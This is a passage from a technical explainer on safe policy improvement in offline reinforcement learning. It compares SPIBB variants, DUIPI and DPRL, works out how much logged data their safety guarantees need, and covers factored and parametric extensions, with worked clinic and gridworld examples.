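None of the tuned versions had a useful guarantee. For the soft methods, the researchers set delta to 1, which allows a 100% chance of failure. In the random environments, the best epsilon for the repaired algorithm was 2, which allows a loss of at least 20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

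The strongest competitor was DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration), which Schneegass and colleagues published in 2010. DUIPI doesn't limit changes to the baseline. It estimates the variance of each action's value, then chooses actions using

adjusted value(s,a) = Q(s,a) − xi × √( variance of Q(s,a) )

where xi sets the size of the penalty. It computes the variance step by step along with the value, adding up the uncertainty in the transition probabilities, in the rewards and in the values of later actions. "Diagonal" means that it ignores correlations between the errors of different pairs, which makes it much faster.

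If the true value is normally distributed around the estimate, it exceeds the adjusted value with 99% probability when xi is 2.33. The best settings in the comparison were far less cautious, at 0.1 in the random environments (about 54%) and 0.5 on the river (about 69%). DUIPI also sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the logs, which is dangerous, so Scholl and colleagues blocked these actions wherever an alternative existed, and the results improved a great deal.

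In the random environments, DUIPI's worst runs were better than any other method's once the dataset reached about 100 trajectories, but DUIPI did poorly on the river. With stricter settings and far more data, it did well there too. Scholl and colleagues set DUIPI for 99% confidence and limited the repaired soft algorithm to a loss of 8 points. With a million logged steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 38.0 for DUIPI and 32.1 for the repaired algorithm, against 29.5 for a slightly more random baseline. Up to 50,000 steps, though, DUIPI only reproduced the baseline without its random actions.

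### Changing only the well-tested decisions

All the SPIBB variants need the baseline's action probabilities, which a clinic usually doesn't have. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) introduces Decision Points RL (DPRL), which avoids this requirement by recommending an action only in some states. In the others, it returns "DEFER" and the doctor decides as before.

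A state is a decision point if at least one action appears there at least N_min times in the logs and has an average return at least as high as the state's average return over all actions. The policy may choose only among actions that meet both conditions.

In the clinic, the doctors prescribed tablets often enough to meet an N_min of 10, but tablets would probably look slightly worse than average because both patients on injections recovered. Injections look better but have only two observations. No action qualifies, so DPRL leaves relapsed patients to the doctors.

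In the four-action example, the average logged return is 1.43. Action 3 is the only frequent action above that average, so DPRL always takes it and scores 2, whether or not action 2 is worthless. Like R-MIN, DPRL does worse than the baseline if action 2 is really worth 6. This mistake is less likely with realistic counts, because action 2 would appear more often in the logs and raise the average that action 3 has to match.

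DPRL then builds a smaller model containing only the decision points, and the planner optimises the policy in this model. Each transition runs from one decision point to the next, however many steps that takes, and includes the results of the states in between, even if those states are rare.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a "forest" problem. One action at the start leads to many states, each rare in the logs but nearly all of them good. A method that penalises rarely visited states avoids this action, even though the logs contain many examples of it turning out well. DPRL needs only the action's average outcome.

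The safety theorem allows a loss of

zeta = V_max / (1 − gamma) × √( (1 / N_min) × ln( C / delta ) )

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N_min observations. SPIBB's bound has a factor of 2^|S| inside the logarithm, so it grows with the number of states even if the baseline never visits most of them. C grows only with the part of the system that the logs cover well. In the clinic C is 2, and zeta is about 61 instead of SPIBB's 469, which is still too large to be useful.

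The proof has a gap because it treats C as a fixed number, although C depends on the same random logs as the returns. Accounting for this dependence would probably change the bound very little, because C enters the bound only through its logarithm.

The 2024 experiments included a 100-state grid with logs from a "careless expert" who played perfectly except in a few states, where the expert took the worst action 90% of the time. Over 500 random datasets, DPRL matched the other methods on average and was safe in its worst runs. SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the expert's probabilities from the logs. DPRL, which doesn't use those probabilities, did better.

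Sharma and colleagues also tested a version for continuous measurements, which counts similar states together. On five Atari games, it learned good policies from 100,000 logged moves. A fully trained program made half of the moves, and a weaker one made the rest.

The real-world test of DPRL used hospital records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. The 16 actions combined four levels of intravenous fluids with four levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The training data covered 500 patient trajectories, and N_min was 50. DPRL deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method whose estimated performance was higher than the doctors'.

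That estimate came from reanalysing old records rather than treating patients, and computing it required the doctors' action probabilities, which training had not needed. Still, a policy that agrees with the doctors on most decisions is much easier to evaluate this way than one that changes every decision. Doctors could also review its few recommendations by hand.

In return, DPRL misses some improvements, because it evaluates each action as if the baseline made all later decisions. Suppose a treatment works only if the doctor changes the dose at the next visit, which doctors rarely do. The treatment's average return in the logs will be low, so DPRL excludes it, even if the logs contain enough data to show that the two changes together would help. SPIBB can find such combinations because it re-evaluates every action after each round. The repaired soft algorithm has a similar limitation to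 DPRL, since its second balance also measures advantage over the baseline. The continuous version of DPRL plans only one step ahead and must store all the training data.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Method | What it may do with rarely tried actions | Needs the baseline's probabilities | Safety theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Copy the baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Take them less often | Yes | No |
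| Soft-SPIBB | Change them within a budget | Yes | No, the published proof fails |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Change them within a budget, if logged returns support the new policy | Yes | Yes, if the returns are independent |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Reduce them freely, increase them within a budget | Yes | No |
| DUIPI | Anything, after a penalty for uncertainty | No | Only if values are normally distributed and its variance estimates are right |
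| DPRL | Defer to the baseline, or replace them with a well-tested action | No | Yes, apart from the loose end about C |

For a software system that logs its own action probabilities, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB has the best test results of the SPIBB family. It's a reasonable choice when the organisation can watch the new policy closely and reverse a mistake, or when the baseline sometimes takes bad actions, because it can make those actions less likely on limited evidence.

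An organisation that has to show a regulator a proof should choose between SPIBB and the repaired soft algorithm. The soft algorithm lets the organisation set the maximum loss in advance, and it performed better in the 2022 tests. The bound in SPIBB's theorem includes the predicted gain, so with enough data it can certify that the new policy is better than the baseline. The theorems for the soft algorithm and DPRL can only guarantee a limit on the loss.

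DPRL suits hospitals and other places where people make the decisions and will keep making most of them. It's less suitable for replacing an automatic controller, because the old controller has to keep running to handle every deferred decision. DUIPI is worth trying when the logs are very large and the baseline is too poor to justify staying close to it.

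## Calculating how much data the guarantee needs

SPIBB's safety theorem relates the count threshold N_min to the allowed loss zeta, so an organisation can choose either one and calculate the other. Either way, guaranteeing an acceptable loss takes far more data than any realistic log contains. Tighter formulas from 2023 narrow the gap, but it remains enormous.

### From a threshold to a guaranteed loss

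With probability at least 1 − delta, the theorem limits the loss to

zeta = 4 × V_max / (1 − gamma) × √( (2 / N_min) × ln( 2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / delta ) ) − G

As before, the square root is the error bar on an unfrozen state-action pair, V_max is the largest absolute value of the return, and G is the gain that M-hat predicts. When gamma is 0.95, dividing by 1 − gamma multiplies the error by 20.

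The logarithm includes |S| × |A| because the error bars for all state-action pairs have to be right at once. This adds little to the data requirement, since logarithms grow slowly. A stricter delta also adds little. In the example below, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 requires only 18% more data. The term 2^|S| adds the most, because its logarithm is 0.69 × |S|, which grows in direct proportion to the number of states.

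For a problem with 25 states, four actions, gamma at 0.95, V_max at 1 and delta at 0.1, the logarithm is 24.9, of which the factor 2^|S| contributes 17.3. With N_min at 10, the square root is 2.23, and multiplying it by 80 gives a first term of about 179. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so no policy could do worse than another by more than 2.

The 2019 gridworld has these dimensions. Its baseline scores 0.4 and no return is negative, so a new policy can lose at most 0.4. Ignoring G, N_min would have to be about two million for the theorem to rule out even a policy that never finds the goal. The largest datasets in that experiment had 10,000 trajectories, or a few hundred thousand moves spread over 100 state-action pairs.

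The best policy in the gridworld is only 0.2 better than the baseline, so an accurate M-hat can't predict a gain of more than about 0.2. The bound can certify an improvement only if its first term is smaller than the predicted gain, and getting that term below 0.2 takes eight million samples of each state-action pair.

### From a loss to a threshold

Nobody knows G before running the algorithm, so a calculation in advance sets it to zero. This is the cautious choice, because G can't be negative. Solving for the threshold gives

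N_min = 32 × V_max² / ( zeta² × (1 − gamma)² ) × ln( 2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / delta )

For zeta = 0.1 in the same example, the factor before the logarithm is 1.28 million and the threshold is 31.9 million. With 100 states instead of 25, the logarithm rises to 78.3 and the threshold to about 100 million. The log needs that many samples of each state-action pair that SPIBB may change, not that many in total.

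Most of this data requirement comes from the factor before the logarithm. A loss of at most 0.1 requires an error bar of zeta × (1 − gamma) / (4 × V_max), or 0.00125. For an action with two possible outcomes, that means estimating a probability to within about 0.0006. Estimating one probability that precisely, at 95% confidence, can take about 2.5 million samples.

The threshold also varies greatly from problem to problem because of the squares in the formula. Raising gamma from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the threshold by 25 if V_max stays the same, and by 625 if V_max grows in proportion to the horizon.

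The clinic has only two states, so 2^|S| is small. But its returns go up to 10, and at delta = 0.05 and zeta = 0.2 it would still need 55 million samples before it could change the share of injections. It records two injections a year, so collecting that many would take about 27 million years. Centring the returns on zero halves V_max and reduces the time to about seven million years.

Scholl and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2022 when they looked for settings that would give useful guarantees on the Wet Chicken river. They allowed a loss of 8 points from a baseline that scores 29.5. This guarantee is weak, because it allows a score of 21.5, which is barely better than the 20.7 that random paddling earns. Even so, at delta = 0.05, SPIBB would need about 2.07 million samples per state-action pair. The paper gives 1,832,114, but that is the result for delta = 0.95. The thresholds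 that had worked best in their performance tests were 7 and 10 samples per pair.

On the river, the baseline took each of its non-preferred actions 4% of the time, so collecting two million samples of one such action would take about 50 million visits to a single state. Scholl and colleagues concluded that SPIBB would return the baseline, and they left SPIBB out of the test.

Laroche and colleagues think the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Removing it would cut every threshold to a quarter, but the threshold for the 25-state example would still be eight million.

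### Where the term 2^|S| comes from

The proof measures the error in M-hat by the L1 distance between observed frequencies and true probabilities, which it bounds with Weissman's inequality. This distance is twice the largest error in M-hat's probability for any group of next states. For example, if M-hat puts the chance of ending up in one of three particular states at 0.50 and the true chance is 0.45, the distance is at least 0.10.

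To show that the distance is small, the proof therefore has to bound the error for every group at once. A set of k states has 2^k groups, counting the empty one and the whole set. With 25 states there are about 33.5 million groups, and each uses up a share of the accepted failure probability.

Most actions can't lead to every state. In the random environments of 2019, each action led to four of the 50 states. Laroche and colleagues still had to allow for all |S| states, rather than 4, because their proof works with options instead of single actions. An option continues through frozen actions until the policy has a real choice again, and a long enough run of frozen actions can end in any state.

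Wienhöft and colleagues describe the exponent as a stand-in for the branching factor, the largest number of next states that any action can have. Without prior knowledge of the environment, one has to assume this number is |S|. They rewrite the problem so that the branching factor is always two.

### Rewriting a transition as a chain of two-way choices

Suppose the clinic starts recording partial recovery as a third state. After a prescription of tablets, a relapsed patient is stable at the next visit with probability 0.5, partly recovered with probability 0.3 and still in relapse with probability 0.2. Two yes-or-no questions can describe the same transition. The first is whether the patient is stable, and the answer is yes with probability 0.5. The second applies only to patients who aren't stable and is whether the patient is partly recovered. The answer is yes with probability 0.3/0.5,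 or 0.6.

In the rewritten MDP, tablets lead to "stable" or to a new auxiliary state for "not stable", each with probability 0.5. The auxiliary state has a single action, which leads to "partly recovered" with probability 0.6 and to "relapse" with probability 0.4. Multiplying along the chain gives the original probabilities of 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) for "partly recovered" and 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) for "relapse". With k next states, the chain needs k − 2 auxiliary states.

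Auxiliary states give no reward, and the discount factor doesn't apply in them. If it did, patients who reached "relapse" through an auxiliary state would have their later rewards discounted one extra time. Under these rules, every policy has the same performance in the rewritten MDP as in the original.

The logs can be rewritten in the same way without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose the logs record 200 prescriptions of tablets, after which 100 patients were stable, 60 had partly recovered and 40 were still in relapse.

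| Question | Samples | Yes | No | Estimated probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable? | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| If not, partly recovered? | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |

An MDP estimated from the rewritten logs gives partial recovery a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as the 60/200 in M-hat. The rewritten logs have 300 entries instead of 200 but contain no new information.

This rewriting leaves performance unchanged in both the real environment and M-hat, so a guarantee proved for the rewritten problem also holds for the original one. The user runs SPIBB on the original logs as before, without carrying out the rewriting, and only changes the formula used in the calculation.

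The price of the rewriting is a larger number of states, at most |S|² × |A| in total. For 25 states and four actions, this is 2,500 states and 10,000 state-action pairs in place of 100 pairs. Putting the larger number of pairs and a branching factor of two into the original theorem gives

zeta = 4 × V_max / (1 − gamma) × √( (2 / N_min) × ln( 8 × |S|² × |A|² / delta ) ) − G

The exponential term is gone, and the threshold now grows with the logarithm of the number of states. In the 25-state example, replacing 2^25 with 2² reduces the logarithm by 15.9, while having a hundred times as many pairs adds 4.6, so it falls from 24.9 to 13.6.

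Allowing three outcomes at each step instead of two would need fewer auxiliary states but a larger exponent. Wienhöft and colleagues show that these two effects cancel exactly, so three outcomes are as good as two, and that any larger number is worse. They chose two because it permits the further improvement described below.

The new formula requires less data only if 2^|S| is larger than 4 × |S| × |A|, which with four actions means at least seven states. For the original two-state clinic, it would require 69 million samples instead of 55 million.

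### The auxiliary states and a gap in the proof

An auxiliary state has fewer samples than the pair it belongs to (100 instead of 200 in the example), and the last states in a long chain may have only a few. If the proof required N_min samples at every auxiliary state, the advantage of the rewriting could disappear.

Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this by treating the action in every auxiliary state as frozen, however many samples it has. This doesn't restrict the policy, because each auxiliary state has only one action. They then apply the two-outcome error bar only to the original pairs, which have at least N_min samples when unfrozen.

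This step looks incomplete because an error bar for the first question doesn't cover the errors at the later ones. Options continue through frozen actions, so an option that starts with tablets goes through the whole chain and can end in any of the original next states. Its error therefore includes the errors at all the later questions.

The missing part can be large. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability. With four actions and the other settings as before, the new formula requires 26.8 million samples for zeta = 0.1. With that many samples, the L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities would typically be about 0.005, four times the 0.00125 limit that the proof requires.

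The result may still be true. A policy's performance depends on the average value of the next state, and for a policy fixed in advance, the error in estimating that average doesn't grow with the number of next states. But SPIBB chooses its policy using the same logs, and a complete proof would have to account for that. Engelen and colleagues accepted the result in 2025, using a version of it and calling it the best bound currently known. An organisation that expects a regulator to check the mathematics would be safer with the original formula.

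### A shorter error bar from the beta distribution

When an action has only two outcomes, estimating its transition probabilities is like estimating the bias of a coin. Weissman's inequality works for any number of outcomes but is looser than necessary for two, so Wienhöft and colleagues replace it with a direct calculation.

The calculation begins with a uniform prior, under which every value of the unknown probability p is equally likely. After k₁ samples with the first outcome and k₂ with the second, the posterior for p is a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. The new error bar is the length of an interval that contains p with the required posterior probability. For a given number of samples, the interval is longest when the two outcomes are equally common. Using this longest interval for every pair makes the error bar depend only on the pair's sample count.

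The limit on the loss becomes

zeta = 4 × V_max / (1 − gamma) × ( 1 − 2 × q ) − G

where q is the point below which a beta distribution with both parameters equal to N_min/2 + 1 has a probability of delta / (2 × |S|² × |A|²). No formula gives N_min directly, but a computer can find it by trying values, halving the range each time.

(This is the version in the paper's summary of its bounds. The theorem itself has q where the summary has 2 × q, which must be a misprint. As data accumulate, q approaches one half, so the printed theorem would never let the first term fall below half its maximum, however large the log.)

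In the clinic example, half of the 198 patients prescribed tablets recovered. At 95% confidence for this pair alone, Weissman's inequality gives an error bar of 0.19, which puts the true recovery rate between 0.40 and 0.60. The beta distribution gives an error bar of 0.14, which puts the rate between 0.43 and 0.57. The clinic would need about twice as many patients to get an error bar that short from Weissman's inequality. This reduction in data is smaller at the much stricter confidence levels that a guarantee over thousands of pairs requires.

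This error bar is Bayesian because it uses a prior, whereas Weissman's inequality is frequentist. The choice of prior matters little here, because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding two observations to millions.

A uniform prior over three or more next states doesn't give a uniform prior for every question in the chain. If the prior is uniform over "stable", "partly recovered" and "relapse", for example, the prior for the first question leans towards "not stable". Wienhöft and colleagues show that such a prior counts as more observations than a uniform one and can only shorten the error bar, so the error bar calculated for a uniform prior is long enough here too.

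### The three requirements compared

The table shows how many million samples each unfrozen pair needs under each formula. It uses the settings that Wienhöft and colleagues chose for their own comparison, with four actions, gamma = 0.95, V_max = 1, delta = 0.1 and zeta = 0.1.

| Number of states | Original SPIBB | Two-way choices | Two-way choices and beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
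| 100 | 100.2 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 901.7 | 26.8 | 21.6 |

Going from 25 to 1,000 states multiplies the original data requirement by 28 but less than doubles the other two. In large problems, most of the reduction comes from the two-way choices. The beta interval cuts the requirement by another 28% at 25 states and 20% at 1,000.

Wienhöft and colleagues say that using two-way choices reduces the data needed by a factor of ten for around 100 states. But their formulas give a factor of about five at 100 states, or six with the beta interval. The factor reaches ten at about 250 states.

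They acknowledge that even the lowest of these figures is infeasible in practice. Reducing the logarithm further won't change that, because even if it fell to 1, the first two formulas would still require 1.28 million samples per pair to reach the required error bar of 0.00125. A practical guarantee would need a proof that doesn't assume the largest possible error, in the most harmful direction, at every step. Alternatively, the user could accept a much larger zeta, but on the river even a loss limit of 8 points was too strict. The two newer formulas reduce the requirement there from about 2.07 million samples per pair to 1.18 million and 870,000.

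### The 2023 experiments

Since nobody could collect that much data, Wienhöft and colleagues tested the two new formulas indirectly. They set a threshold for SPIBB by hand and calculated the corresponding zeta. They then calculated the threshold that gives the same zeta under each new formula, and ran SPIBB again with those thresholds.

For the gridworld, a hand-set threshold of 100 gives a first term of about 56. The formula for two-way choices gives the same value at a threshold of 55, and the formula with the beta interval gives it at about 28. The algorithm is the same in all three cases, but a lower threshold lets it change the policy sooner.

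They did this on the gridworld, the river and the resource-gathering problem that they also used to compare SPIBB with plain optimisation. The river's baseline came from Q-learning, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. The resource-gathering baseline followed the optimal policy, except that it took each of the other actions with probability 1 in 100,000.

On all three problems, SPIBB approached the optimal policy with less data under either new threshold than under the original. The beta version needed the least. In the gridworld, it began to improve on the baseline with datasets about half the size that the original SPIBB needed. On all three problems, the size of the whole dataset needed fell by roughly the same factor as the threshold per pair, though this was not guaranteed.

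These results show the effect of a lower threshold, which a user could also see by lowering N_min by hand. They don't test the new guarantees, because the zeta that all three versions share is far larger than any possible loss. Matching thresholds by such a large zeta can give absurd results. In the gridworld, a hand-set threshold below 50 has a first term above 80, but the beta formula never exceeds 80, even with no data. For the thresholds of 10 and 20 that worked well in 2019, the matching beta threshold would therefore be zero, which turns SPIBB into plain optimisation.

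### Guarantees that need less data

Some other methods can give stronger guarantees from the same logs. Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired soft algorithm and DUIPI on the river with large logs, and also calculated the score each could guarantee.

| Method | Guaranteed score with a million steps | Average score of the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| The same with error bars that use the variance | 21.5 | 35.4 |
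| DUIPI | 37.6 | 38.0 |

The second row replaces Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of observations, with an inequality from Maurer and Pontil that also uses how much the returns vary. Where returns vary little, the error bars are shorter and the same budget allows larger changes. The guarantee is the same in both rows because the user sets it in advance.

A stricter delta of 0.001 again made little difference, lowering the first score in the table from 32.1 to 31.9 and the second from 35.4 to 34.9. Halving the allowed loss to 4 points lowered the scores more, to 30.9 and 33.2.

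The guarantees were designed to hold in 99% of runs but held in all of them, so they are probably looser than necessary. DUIPI's guarantee is by far the most informative, but it requires stronger assumptions than the soft algorithm's. With 500,000 steps, DUIPI guaranteed a score of 37.2, well above the baseline's 29.5. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it guaranteed at most 28.2, which is below the baseline.

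### Setting the threshold by hand

Researchers therefore still set N_min by hand and calculate zeta afterwards, if at all. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the usual approach in 2026 and calls the counts required for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large". Engelen and colleagues see this practice as evidence that existing methods scale badly with the amount of data they need.

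With a hand-set threshold, the theorem remains true but its bound is too loose to be useful. At N_min = 20 in the gridworld, it guarantees with 90% confidence that the new policy loses no more than about 126 minus the predicted gain, when the most it could lose is 0.4. SPIBB doesn't use delta once N_min is fixed, so a stricter delta changes the reported zeta but not the policy. A more lenient delta barely tightens the bound. At N_min = 10, accepting a 99% chance of failure would only reduce the first term of zeta from 179 to 170.

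The theorem shows that the possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_min as N_min grows. This supports choosing a higher threshold when mistakes are serious, but a user can't determine from it whether 10 is enough.

Frozen actions keep the baseline's probabilities at any threshold, and verifying this requires no statistics. An auditor can check it by comparing the two policies with the counts, and can also list every state in which the policies differ; in the clinic, there are none.

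For the states on the list, the evidence for setting the threshold N_min to a value like 10 or 20 comes from simulations, where researchers could generate thousands of datasets and look at the worst results. An organisation with a reasonable simulator of its own system can run the same test before choosing N_min. Without one, it has to use a threshold chosen for other problems, which may not resemble its own.

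## Using known structure to need less data

SPIBB treats the data for each state-action pair separately. Ten samples of an action in one state don't count towards the same action in another state, even if the system's operators know that it works the same way in both. Operators who don't know the transition probabilities may still know which of them are equal, which variables affect which, or which outcomes can't happen, and this knowledge can replace data.

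### Counting by variable instead of by state

A state is often a list of variables, such as the temperatures of the rooms in a building. Ten rooms with five temperature levels each make almost ten million states. But a room exchanges heat only with its neighbours, so its next temperature depends on the heating, its own temperature and its neighbours' temperatures. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) adapted SPIBB to factored models, in which each variable has a short list of "parents". These are the variables whose current values affect its next value.

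The user supplies these lists but not the probabilities. To estimate a variable's next value, the algorithm pools all logged visits with the same action and the same parent values, whatever the other variables were. It multiplies the estimates for all the variables to get the probability of a complete next state. This assumes the variables' outcomes are independent once their parents are known. A state-action pair stays frozen until every variable's estimate for that pair has enough samples.

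For each variable, the safety theorem requires

samples = (2 × n² / e²) × ln( C × 2^k / delta )

where n is the number of variables, k is the number of values this variable can take, C is the number of separate distributions to estimate, and e is the error allowed in a complete transition. The corresponding number for standard SPIBB is (2 / e²) × ln( |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / delta ). The exponent falls from the number of states to k. In return the formula gains a factor of n², because the variables' errors add up and each may use only 1/n of the allowed error.

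One of the paper's test problems has eight computers in a ring, each either working or broken, which makes 256 states. There are nine actions, and each computer's next condition depends on itself and its two neighbours. At delta = 0.1, the factored threshold is 3.4 times the standard one. However, 32 states share each combination of a computer and its neighbours, so if the logs cover the states evenly, samples accumulate 32 times faster. The net saving is a factor of about nine. With 20 computers the threshold is itself about 150 times lower than the standard one, and 131,072 states share each combination. (The later bound based on two-way choices would cancel the saving for eight computers but not for 20.)

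Pooling also makes it possible to improve a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, which standard SPIBB can't do. A factored model can predict the effects of an action untried in one state from other states where the baseline took it and the parent variables had the same values. In the computer network, Simão and Spaan tested a baseline that always took the second-best action, and only the factored algorithms improved on it.

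Their other test was Taxi, a standard problem with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The factored version improved on the baseline with 20 trajectories, while standard SPIBB needed 50. With 50 trajectories, the baseline scored −25.9 on average, standard SPIBB −24.4 and factored SPIBB −5.9. Plain optimisation in the factored model scored higher still, at 5.6, but fell below the baseline when it had only a few trajectories. The researchers set each threshold to the lowest value that kept the method safe in simulation.

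### When nobody knows the parents

An expert may not be able to list every variable's parents in a large system. Simão and Spaan, in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, call known structure "a strong assumption that frequently is not satisfied". Their extension learns each variable's parents from the logs and needs only an upper limit on the number of parents.

They tried two existing search methods. One accepts a list of parents if adding other variables to it barely changes the estimated probabilities. The other, k-meteorologists, compares how well two lists predict the logged transitions and drops the worse one once their predictions have differed often enough. If a method can't determine a prediction for a state-action pair, that pair stays frozen. The safety theorem still holds if the upper limit on the number of parents is correct.

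Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measures how much more data is needed when the structure is unknown. In a simulated stock-trading problem, factored SPIBB found the optimal policy with about 50 trajectories when given the parents and about 200 when it learned them with k-meteorologists. Standard SPIBB needed 10,000. In Taxi, whose variables don't separate as neatly, learning the structure took slightly more data than ignoring it. On small datasets from the trading and network problems, both search methods missed many true parents. Simão ran each of these tests only 50 times, too few to measure a 1% failure rate.

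The thesis also describes a test in a simulated steel plant, where the policy decides when to send each ladle of scrap metal into production. Standard and factored SPIBB both improved on the plant's own rule, raising output and reducing idle time. But the plant's rule covered only the situations that normally arise under it, so a small change in policy could lead to a situation where SPIBB had no baseline to copy.

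### Pooling pairs that share a probability

Some systems have structure that lists of parents don't capture. On a slippery grid, for example, a robot may slip with the same probability wherever it is and whichever way it tries to go. Engelen and colleagues describe such knowledge with a parametric MDP, which gives the probability of each transition as a formula containing unknown parameters. In their version of the five-by-five gridworld, every move goes the intended way with probability p and each of the other three ways with probability (1 − p)/3. The value of p can be unknown, as long as it's known to be the same for every move.

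Their algorithm, parametric SPIBB, differs from standard SPIBB by pooling the samples of all pairs with the same set of labels. It estimates transition probabilities from the pooled samples and compares their number with N_min. With N_min at 200, parametric SPIBB needs 200 logged moves, made anywhere in the grid, to unfreeze all 100 pairs. Standard SPIBB needs at least 20,000, and far more if the baseline rarely takes some actions.

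Pooling of this kind is called parameter tying. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses it to narrow the range of values a robust planner must consider for each probability. The method can pool single transitions because each has its own range. Parametric SPIBB pools two pairs only if all their labels match, because single estimates borrowed from different pairs might not add up to 1.

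SPIBB's safety proof requires N_min trial runs of each whole option, including any frozen actions that follow the first one. Engelen and colleagues argue that pooling leaves the proof unchanged because it only merges identical experiments. That is true of a single transition, but pooling can unfreeze an action that the baseline has hardly ever taken in a given state, and the logs then contain almost no record of what happens after it there.

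Suppose the clinic can also refer relapsed patients to a specialist, and a referral always goes through. Every certain transition has the same label, 1, so parametric SPIBB pools referrals with other steps with certain outcomes. If the logs contain enough of those steps, it unfreezes referrals after a single one. The specialist has one treatment, which works 30% of the time, and the only patient referred so far recovered. M-hat then puts the treatment's success rate at 100%, and the new policy refers every relapsed patient. Standard SPIBB would keep referrals frozen until the logs contained N_min of them, and by then the logs would also contain N_min results from the specialist.

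The proof for factored SPIBB has the same gap. It doesn't matter in the gridworld, where all pairs unfreeze together, but elsewhere a user should check which frozen actions can follow a newly unfrozen one.

### Removing actions before seeing any data

Some actions are suboptimal whatever the unknown probabilities are. Engelen and colleagues find them by computing two values for each state. The best-case value assumes that every action leads to the most favourable of its possible next states. The worst-case value assumes that every action leads to the least favourable one, and that the planner chooses the best actions under that assumption. If an action's best-case value is below the worst-case value of its state, no optimal policy takes that action, so the algorithm can remove it. This requires the rewards and the list of possible next states for each action, but no logs.

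Suppose the owner of a worn machine has three choices, and gamma is 0.9:

- Scrapping it brings in 4 immediately and ends the process.
- Repairing it costs 2, after which it earns either 0.5 or 1 per period forever.
- Ignoring the wear earns 1 now, after which the machine earns either nothing or 0.2 per period forever.

An income of 1 per period forever is worth 10, which the owner multiplies by 0.9 because the income starts in the next period. A repair is therefore worth at most −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

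| Action | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap | 4 | 4 |
| Repair | 2.5 | 7 |
| Ignore | 1 | 2.8 |

The worst-case value of the state is 4, because the owner can always scrap the machine. Ignoring the wear can't earn more than 2.8, so the algorithm removes that option. It keeps the option to repair, because repairing might earn 7.

Pruning can help SPIBB a good deal. If the baseline ignores the wear 5% of the time and the logs contain two examples of this, standard SPIBB has to keep ignoring it 5% of the time, but pruning lets it stop. In the original clinic, though, pruning removes nothing, because either treatment might cure every patient or none.

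The theorem compares the removed action with optimal behaviour, so it may not rule out doing worse than the baseline. A state's worst-case value can depend on good decisions later. If the baseline makes those later decisions badly and SPIBB has frozen them, moving probability from the removed action to the supposedly better one could lower performance. This can't happen with the machine, since scrapping it ends the process. The experiments were unlikely to expose the problem, because pruning had an effect in only two environments and the baselines there took the optimal action 95% of the time.

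### Solving for the unknown probabilities

Comparing actions by their best and worst cases is crude because it treats each outcome as if it might always happen, and it ignores parameters that actions share. Suppose a component works with probability p. One action succeeds if the component works once, and another succeeds only if it works twice in a row. Success is worth 200 and failure −50. Both actions have a good best case and a bad worst case, so game-based pruning keeps both. But their chances of success are p and p², and p² is smaller than p unless p is 0 or 1, so the second action is never the better choice.

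To catch such cases, Engelen and colleagues use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that checks whether any values of the unknowns satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. They write the value of every state and action as an equation in the unknown parameters, then use the solver to search for parameter values at which a given action would be as good as the best one in its state. If no such values exist, they can remove the action.

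This is more powerful than comparing best and worst cases, but it was far too slow. The researchers tested it on a single state-action pair of the 25-state gridworld. One solver, Z3, took six hours to show that the pair could not be removed. Another, cvc5, had not produced an answer after 12 hours. At six hours each, checking all 100 pairs in sequence would take 25 days. The researchers ran both solvers with default settings and suggest that a better encoding might help. They left the method out of their main experiments.

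### The 2025 experiments

Those experiments compared standard SPIBB against pooling, game-based pruning, and the two combined, in five environments. N_min was 200, and the researchers ran every test with 1,024 random seeds. For each baseline, they took an optimal policy and moved some of its probability to the other actions. They moved 50% in the gridworld, 20% in resource gathering and 5% in the other three environments.

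| Environment | States | Actions | Unknown parameters | What reduced the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | Pooling |
| Resource gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | Pooling |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | Pruning |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | Both |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | Pooling |

Pruning made SPIBB about 100 times more data-efficient in the environments where it removed anything. Pooling improved data efficiency by a factor of more than 100 in the gridworld and rock-paper-scissors. Combining pruning and pooling worked best in Taxi.

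However, the worst runs sometimes fell below the baseline in Taxi, resource gathering and rock-paper-scissors, and they fell further with pooling than without. This contradicts the paper's claim that parametric SPIBB is guaranteed to do at least as well as standard SPIBB. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong shared estimate affects many state-action pairs at once.

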